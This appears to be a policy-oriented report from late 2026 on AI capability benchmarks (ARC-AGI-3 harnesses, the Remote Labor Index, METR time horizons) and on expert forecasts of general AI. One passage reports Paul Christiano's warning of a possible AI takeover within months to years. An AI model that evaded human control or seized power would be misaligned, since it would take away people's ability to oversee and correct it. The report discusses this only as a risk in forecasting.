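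| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.4% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Probably Provider Adapter | 97.7% |
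| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Probably Provider Adapter | 99.1% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% |

Opus 5 had already reached 30.2 percent in July, so Astra's result was less sudden than it looked. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's score to stronger logical reasoning.

ARC Prize's November list gives one score per model without naming the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra used a provider adapter. The list gives the September Astra 99.95 percent, which matches its adapter run, so Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 probably used adapters too. Comparing their scores with Astra's 62.7 percent is therefore unreliable.

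### What each harness let the model keep

OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, where it does most of its thinking. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes accompanying them, but once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part too. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

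According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores used one standard approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. By September it was running Astra both with and without such settings. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

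The extra memory made more difference than extra reasoning. Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", while its best score with the Standard harness was 62.7 percent, at maximum effort. The 99.9 percent run was also cheaper, at $18,817 against $26,098.

The lower figure is the right one for comparing Astra with earlier models. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two models used different harnesses. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, makes the same comparison in its results table and discloses the different harness in a footnote. The like-for-like increase, from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, is still very large.

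The higher figure better describes what customers can get, because any developer can turn on the same settings. A regulator who wants to know what users could do with a model should look at the higher figure too. It is probably also the fairer comparison with people, because the human testers remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next, and the adapter gave Astra something similar without telling it anything about the games. ARC Prize believes that a future general AI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, but the Standard score partly measures how well a model writes notes to itself, a useful skill that the human testers did not need.

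This argument does not extend to harnesses that engineers build for these particular games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program and plan with it. They reported about 99 percent on the public games with models older than Astra. The people who designed the method deserve part of the credit for that score. ARC Prize found that such help may not transfer to other games. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another. Chollet's rule, as quoted by the technology blog Noqta, excludes harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allows general settings that are available to every user.

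### Fewer moves than people

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median among people who finished the level, so the comparison is with the more successful testers. Once a leading model had learned how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even after learning to win.

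Astra was efficient in moves but expensive. Its maximum-effort adapter run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. The scoring also doesn't account for how long a model thinks between moves.

The action count also leaves out training, which is a larger omission. It starts with the first move of the game, while Chollet's 2019 definition takes account of everything a system already knows and has experienced. ARC Prize tries to limit the advantage from training by making the private games unlike the public ones. Even so, the result shows that Astra learns these games in few moves, but not how much experience it needed to become so good at learning them. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that similar efficiency does not show that a person and a model have learned in the same way.

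### Why ARC Prize did not call it general AI

ARC Prize called Astra meaningful progress and a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Its main reason was that the games are narrow. They share one format, and each has fixed rules and a definite goal. Outside a game, the same action can have different results on different days, and people often disagree about what counts as success.

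Two other results support ARC Prize's caution. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs scored 72.56 percent to win the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition, which uses a separate set of private games. If a competition entry can do that well, a high score does not require general AI. The Intelligence Index, from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, combines many kinds of task. According to OpenAI's own launch table, Astra scored 61.2 on it, barely above Sol's 60.9 and below the 65.7 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A large jump in general ability should have raised Astra's score on this index too.

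### Are critics moving the goalposts?

ARC Prize has replaced its benchmark twice, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the gap between AI and human-level general AI "definitionally a moving target". Forrester complains that independent experts keep changing the standard. If a harder test replaces every test that is solved, no system could ever qualify as general AI.

So far, ARC Prize has mostly acted fairly. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove general AI, so it did not add that caveat after Astra succeeded. The new test also exposed a real weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 percent on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version, but only 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and better memory only partly closed the gap.

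A test also becomes less informative once models have trained on similar questions. The foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, had trained models on puzzles very like those in the first two versions. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' numerical colour code correctly, though nobody had told it the code or named the test.

ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself and then uses its new abilities to improve further. This next version may be harder to defend, because most people would fail a demanding test of either. A new test that ordinary people can pass and the best models can't would show that the models still lack something. If most people fail it too, the test requires more than ordinary human ability. The case for calling a system general AI, in the sense of matching ordinary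 human abilities, will become strong when researchers try hard to build a test that ordinary people pass and the system fails, and no longer can.

### The ten Marcus-Brundage tasks

Marcus prefers a broader test, which he devised with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, from December 2024, sets out ten tasks. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity; otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. Using a completely separate system for each of the ten tasks would not count. A panel of judges will decide whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, even if nobody has yet tried it.

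The table gives a provisional assessment as of December 2026. Many of the results come from OpenAI's launch announcement, and The Next Web reports that the company changed five figures in it after publication.

| Task | Relevant evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and know when to laugh | OpenAI's launch tests do not cover this | Undecided |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Astra scored 96.3% at finding items in very long texts, which does not require interpreting them | Undecided |
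| Write biographies and obituaries without invented facts | Astra's hallucination rate on an Artificial Analysis knowledge test was 51%, down from 92% for Sol | Undecided |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results; Sol beat a challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after its knowledge cutoff | Probably |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Praise from Harvey, a legal AI company that tested Astra | Undecided |
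| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Astra scored 74.1% and 53.3% on two software benchmarks | Undecided |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | OpenAI's launch tests do not cover this | Undecided |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | OpenAI's launch tests do not cover this | Undecided |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | An internal OpenAI model produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem | Arguably |
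| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Astra helped to formalise the Navier–Stokes proof | Probably |

The evidence on games is good but comes mostly from turn-based ones, and "almost any" game includes fast ones. For proofs, the bet requires success on all 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. One very hard proof doesn't meet that condition, but the judges have to decide whether success is feasible, and the proof makes it look so. The result on the discovery task depends on whether the judges count mathematics as science and on how much the researchers contributed.

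*On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum discussion, quotes Marcus as saying at Astra's launch that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. That claim is now hard to defend for games and proofs. But AI has probably succeeded at only two of the ten and arguably at a third, which is still far short of eight.

Forrester accuses Marcus of helping to write the definition based on a well-educated adult and then shifting to these harder tasks. In fact, the bet came ten months before *A Definition of AGI*. But Forrester is right that the bet demands more than the definition does. Marcus and Brundage say four of the tasks are at the level of ordinary adults, two require experts, and four would stretch the most capable people alive. An AI that did all of the first six would still have to do two of the hardest four to reach eight.

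Brundage could therefore lose the bet even if a system matched a well-educated adult. The tasks involving films, novels and biographies are more useful for judging claims like Huang's than those requiring prize-level work, because most educated adults can follow a film but very few could win an Oscar for writing one.

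## What surveyed experts expect, and how their forecasts have fared

Tests such as ARC-AGI-3 show what a model can do now, but lawmakers also want to know how much time they have, and for that they depend on forecasts. Large groups of experts have usually put human-level AI around the middle of the century or later, while several prominent people in the field now expect it within about three years. Some of the experts' shorter-range forecasts can now be checked against what happened.

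### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed researchers who had published the year before at six leading AI conferences and journals. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2,778 replies in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They believed the survey was the largest of AI researchers up to then.

One group of respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible. AI Impacts defined this as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. A different group estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which AI Impacts called "full automation of labor". Their forecast reached 10 percent in 2037 and 50 percent only in 2116. AI Impacts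 asked both groups to consider only whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

The researchers had changed their forecasts quickly. Between AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median date for HLMI moved only from 2061 to 2060. It then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in little more than a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The date for full automation first moved later, from 2136 to 2164, and then earlier, to 2116.

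### Why two similar questions gave answers 69 years apart

In all three surveys, the researchers expected full automation of jobs more than 60 years later than HLMI. But jobs consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job too, and full automation should arrive at about the same time as HLMI or earlier. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents are unlikely to explain the gap.

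Grace and colleagues do not know why the date for full automation was later, but they point to two differences in the questions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for full automation, the other group had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. These questions probably made people think about the hardest cases, while the HLMI question's phrase "every task" invites a general impression. If so, the later date may reflect more careful thought or an exaggerated sense of how special some jobs are.

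The answer format also affected the forecasts. AI Impacts gave half of the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for the years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for the probabilities. The date by which HLMI had a 50 percent chance of arriving was 17 years away under the first format and 34 years away under the second. In a third method, researchers estimated how much of the distance to human level their own area had covered during their careers. The median projection from these estimates reached human level in 19 years.

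Even the combined curve depends on choices made after the survey. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement. Suppose half the respondents were sure of 2030 and half were sure of 2100. The averaged curve would stay at 50 percent for the 70 years in between, and no single year would represent what the respondents believed as a group.

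Two opposing politicians could therefore quote the same survey accurately, one saying that experts expect human-level AI in 2047 and the other saying 2116. Both figures are three years old and predate the first reasoning models.

### Whether scaling will be enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, conducted a survey for its 2025 Presidential Panel report on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI, and 77 percent prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing general AI directly.

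The question behind the 76 percent concerned a method and did not mention a date, although people often cite the result as evidence that general AI is far off. Someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect general AI by 2030 if they thought researchers would soon find what was missing. The phrase "current AI approaches" is also unclear. Developers have since combined larger models with reinforcement learning, long reasoning and better harnesses, and two respondents could disagree about whether that counts as scaling. The result shows that in 2025 many researchers doubted the simplest route to general AI, but it doesn't show how long other routes will take. It is also hard to see what event would prove those researchers right or wrong.

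Other groups of experts answer differently, as the UK AI Security Institute's interviews showed.

### What the LEAP panel expected in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) tries to avoid some of these problems by repeatedly asking the same people for precise forecasts. Its launch report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The panel also includes superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

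The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Its definition of general AI, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), is strict:

- A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.
- It must do so on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each of those occupations.
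- Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This definition compares AI with how people performed in 2025, so the standard will not rise as workers start using better tools. But one occupation where AI falls short of that standard is enough to delay general AI by this definition, even if machines have taken over most other office work.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most LEAP panelists would agree that such a system existed. On the assumption that this would happen, experts gave a median date of 2050 and superforecasters gave 2047. These conditional dates leave out the possibility that general AI does not arrive this century. Multiplying each year's conditional probability by the 80 percent chance accounts for that possibility.

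| By the year | Chance, assuming it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

So the experts put the chance of general AI by 2050 below 50 percent. The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent (0.5 divided by 0.8). If the conditional chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, that happens in the late 2050s. This date is approximate because the 80 percent and the dates are medians of separate answers, which may come from different panelists.

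Another complication is that LEAP asks panelists to forecast what the panel will say, which led to a mistake in 2025. The institute asked what share of panelists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI at the end of 2030, and reported the average answer, 23 percent, as the probability of rapid progress. Those are different quantities, because a forecaster could be certain that progress would be moderate and still expect 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid. After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected the report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced it. The 2026 question is better because it asks for the chance that a majority will agree, but panelists must still guess how strict their colleagues will be.

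Comparing LEAP with the 2023 survey suggests that wording and sampling still matter a great deal. HLMI covers every task, including physical ones, and requires machines to be cheaper than people. LEAP's definition looks considerably easier to meet, since it leaves out physical work and allows a machine to cost five times as much as a person. The LEAP panelists had also seen more than two further years of rapid progress, yet their overall 50 percent date is about ten years later than the 2047 that AI researchers gave for HLMI.

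The panelists answered before the release of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so some have probably changed their minds. LEAP's next wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, included questions about catastrophes, cybercrime and when a major government will restrict the release of a model, but none about general AI. The May figures therefore appear to be the latest forecasts from a large expert panel of when general AI will arrive.

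### What prominent individuals expect

Leaders of Google DeepMind expect general AI much sooner. The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026) that Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, expected it within two to three years. In August 2025 he had said five to ten years, possibly at the lower end. He defines general AI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed a very hard test, in which a system trained only on what was known in 1911 would have to derive general relativity.

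His co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower standard, "Minimal AGI", which he defines as a system that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. He provisionally estimates a 65% chance of reaching it before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). Such a system could fall well short of LEAP's definition, because a typical person would not outperform a 90th-percentile lawyer, accountant and engineer.

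Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, leads the AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed forecasts and has changed its dates several times. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario set in the year they then considered most likely, though their median dates were somewhat later. By December, improvements to their model had pushed back their median for full automation of coding by three to five years, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Faster progress then brought it forward again. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid 2028. That median is for when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

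The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate and guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point a company would rather use only automated researchers than the best human team without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Different definitions can't explain the gap between this forecast and LEAP's, because theirs requires more capability and they still give it roughly even odds more than 20 years before the LEAP experts' median.

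Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up as large as the one METR's estimate implied, so either the model was wrong or the estimate is too high. METR said it would not be surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate, and it had also acknowledged the limits of its earlier method. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what length of software task AI must be able to complete before it can replace a company's programmers.

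Economist Karthik Tadepalli had at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then became more doubtful.

 

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR measured only the automation of AI research. Many people with longer timelines accept that AI may soon automate this research, but doubt that automated researchers would quickly produce systems that excel at everything else, because other fields require collecting data in the outside world. METR's report has no evidence on that step. Tadepalli also thinks that growth in computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the speed-up.

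In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 299 AI researchers assessed an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of these, 29 percent thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, 47 percent thought it unlikely, and the rest put the chance at about even.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, warns that humans could lose control of AI. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano thinks a takeover could come within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. A takeover might happen before a system met LEAP's definition, or might never happen even if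 one did.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and one of the best-known sceptics, has long argued that scaling up language models will not produce human-level AI. Like the AAAI respondents, he objects mainly to the method. His view would be easier to test if he named tasks that language models will still fail in a given year.

### Forecasts for 2025

People who forecast general AI also make predictions about benchmarks and revenue, which can be checked long before a forecast for 2050. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed forecasts for the end of 2025 by 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through social media or a newsletter. Many were junior AI professionals, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

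| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
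| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on two benchmarks, were somewhat too optimistic about one and were too pessimistic about two. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24 percent on FrontierMath and 71.7 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, so those who answered later had much less improvement left to predict.

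They did worse on events outside the laboratory. Revenue was almost double the median forecast, while public concern about technology rose much less than they expected. OpenAI raised its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which they had given only a 30 percent chance. Many had doubted that models could meaningfully help non-experts with such weapons. For a regulator, this was probably the most important miss in the survey, although one event can't show that 30 percent was an unreasonable estimate.

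People who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on these questions as those who expected it later, so the results did not show who was right about general AI. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Kokotajlo came 41st of 413, though he predicted faster progress on RE-Bench than occurred. Forecasters can agree about next year's scores but disagree by decades about when general AI will arrive, because they disagree about how much the scores mean.

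### Forecasts for 2026

In the eighth LEAP wave, panelists forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that a model can complete with a given success rate. When the survey opened, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80 percent success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's forecast and nearly matched the experts' with more than seven months left in the year.

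Forecasts about mathematics had larger errors. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025 about the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous unsolved questions. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. The most pessimistic quarter gave 30 percent or less, and the most optimistic quarter gave at least 81 percent. About a year later, an internal OpenAI model produced its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on the list. If the solution holds up, the median expert was right that success by 2040 was more likely than not, but still gave a 40 percent chance that it would take more than 15 years, when it took about one.

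AI researchers' forecasts had been further off. In a December 2024 AI Impacts survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd (2026) reports this result in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and admits to a similar mistake. Todd had given only a 7 percent chance of it happening by the end of 2027, thinking there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Progress on FrontierMath, a set of problems with known answers, was also faster than expected. Only 23 percent of LEAP's experts in 2025 predicted that models would have nearly solved it by the end of 2030. By September 2026 the best score was 94 percent.

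Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated the pace of AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts were somewhat closer. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks anyone who assumed that the leaders' six-month predictions would take six to 18 months would have done well. The AI Futures Project estimated that events had moved at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, which many readers had considered extreme.

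These misses may share a cause. Todd's own early forecasts underestimated progress, largely because it had sped up in 2024 and Todd often assumed a rate halfway between the new trend and the older, slower one. If other forecasters made a similar assumption, it would have skewed their forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue alike. If progress slowed, forecasters who had learned to follow the faster trend would all overestimate it. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

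Executives and famous researchers look worse when someone holds them to their deadlines. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tracker, had settled five prominent predictions by September and found only one correct, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses were:

- Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
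- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

These five predictions were chosen because they were prominent, and they are too few to estimate a success rate. But they fit the pattern in the other reviews. People have recently underestimated how fast models would improve on well-defined problems, and some of the boldest overestimates were about AI replacing people in jobs.

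### Who answers, and why

AI Impacts offered each participant $50 and had a response rate of 15 percent. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to take part as the average author. That could bias the results if senior researchers held different views, although seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought extremely bad outcomes were. In all three surveys, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America.

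LEAP gives some evidence on whether experts' professions explain their forecasts. For the first three waves, the Forecasting Research Institute made 408 pairwise comparisons between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and found statistically significant differences in 32. At the threshold it used, chance alone would produce about 20. Economists were not notably sceptical, and industry staff were not notably excited. But only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for one of five leading AI companies, so this is weak evidence about the executives whose predictions make headlines.

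Those executives have an interest in short timelines, which attract investment and staff. Kokotajlo's group also has an interest, because it campaigns for slower development and a late date would weaken its case. So does LeCun, who has founded a company to build a different kind of AI. These interests don't show that a forecast is wrong. In 2026, someone who dismissed every executive's prediction as marketing would have made worse forecasts than someone who accepted the predictions and added some delay.

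Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Someone can know how to train a model without knowing how quickly chip supply will grow or how accurate people's past forecasts have been. But forecasting skill alone has not been a clear advantage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with specialists on 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and found that the two groups performed about equally well overall. The superforecasters did worse on Todd's more recent AI questions. They usually rely heavily on how often similar things happened in the past, which works poorly when the rate of change is itself changing.

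### What a policymaker can take from the spread

The median matters less for policy than the probability that general AI arrives early. Even the LEAP experts, with their strict definition and median of 2050, gave about a 20 percent chance by 2039. A government that prepares for a pandemic with a much smaller yearly probability would not normally ignore that. The experts' recent record in forecasting benchmark results is a reason to put the chance higher, but it is weaker evidence about LEAP's own definition, because doing 90 percent of the tasks in every office job may depend on skills that benchmarks do not cover.

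Current forecasts don't justify the 2016 White House report's confidence that general AI was decades away. They also don't justify planning only for 2027, because Kokotajlo's group has moved its dates by years, both earlier and later, within 18 months.

Lawmakers can avoid choosing a date for general AI by sorting measures by what they would cost if the forecast behind them were wrong. Reports of serious incidents, access for outside testers and technical staff in government are useful for today's models and would cost little to keep if general AI is late. A long halt to training would be very expensive if general AI were 40 years away, so lawmakers would need stronger evidence that the danger is close to justify one. Laws for measures in between can take effect when models reach a measured capability, whatever the year, but they are useful only if officials can test for that capability and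 still have time to act. If METR is right that AI is already speeding up AI research, that time is getting shorter, and governments would have to decide in advance what they will do when a model passes the test.

Few experts think governments have made those preparations. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reported that foreign policy specialists disagreed widely about what frontier AI would look like by 2035, but almost all agreed that governments were failing to keep pace with it.

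## How much paid human work current systems can do

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) and METR's time horizon come closer than reasoning tests to measuring whether a model's work is good enough for an employer to pay for. The RLI counts how many real freelance projects an AI finishes to a standard a client would accept. METR's time horizon, which the LEAP panel tried to forecast, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete. By mid-2026, the best models had roughly even odds of completing software tasks that take a skilled person two working days, but they failed about five out of six freelance projects.

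### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. It contains 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Professionals spent more than 6,000 hours on them and charged about $144,000 in total. The average project took 28.9 hours, though half took 11.5 hours or less.

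The AI receives the client's brief and the input files. Three judges compare its work with the professional's and decide, by majority, whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. The judges agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but high agreement is easier to reach when nearly every project fails. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex.

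At launch the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5 percent of the projects. These were mostly cheap ones, worth $1,720 in total, or 1.2 percent of the value of all the projects. In a review of roughly 400 evaluations, 45.6 percent of the AI deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7 percent were incomplete and 17.6 percent had corrupt or unusable files, with some having several faults. Common failures included videos far shorter than the client wanted, such as eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and houses that changed appearance from one view to the next. The few successes were mainly in sound editing, logos, written reports and code for interactive charts.

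In one project, the client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut stone instead of an emerald-cut one. The AI had a reference photo and a table of specifications, and had to produce a 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in rose and yellow gold. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 made a much better ring than earlier models. But the prongs that hold the stone were rounded and crude, and a client would not have accepted the result.

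### The rise to about 16 percent

Claude Opus 4.6 raised the best score to 4.2 percent in early 2026. In July, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent, and Claude Fable 5 scored about 16 percent.

Published figures for Fable 5 differ slightly. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave 16.1 percent on 6 July, while the Center for AI Safety's page and the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* give 15.8. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the higher figure covers only the 218 of 240 projects that judges had scored before the US government restricted access to the model. Thirty-five successes out of 218 is 16.1 percent. The lower figure fits 38 out of 240, so the team probably scored the other 22 projects later and found three more successes, though neither the Center for AI Safety nor Scale Labs says so.

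The rise reflects changes in the test setup as well as better models. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project and, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), only an hour to finish. In July each model had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. A second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the model then revised it. The July figures are therefore a better guide to what a buyer could get, but they are not directly comparable with the 2.5 percent. The jump from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is stronger evidence that the models improved, since the two had the same setup apart from the budget.

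No RLI score for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 appears to be public. The best available figure is five months old and probably too low for today's leading models.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The version it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. To find the length of a task, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took. Training a simple classifier, for example, takes a person about 45 minutes.

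Each model then attempts every task several times. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. The formula that METR (2026) gives in a March note on its modelling choices can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. The 50% horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The slope, β, sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the curve uses the logarithm of length, lengthening a task from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as lengthening it from eight hours to 16.

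METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of only 3.1 hours. Both estimates fit a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon. An 80% chance of success requires (t/h)^β to equal 1/4, so if h is exactly 16 hours and t is 3.1 hours, β is about 0.845. These values of h and β determine the chance of success at every other task length.

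| Task length for a person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | 0.56 to 1 | 36% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 4 hours | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 3.1 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 10.4 to 1 | 91% |

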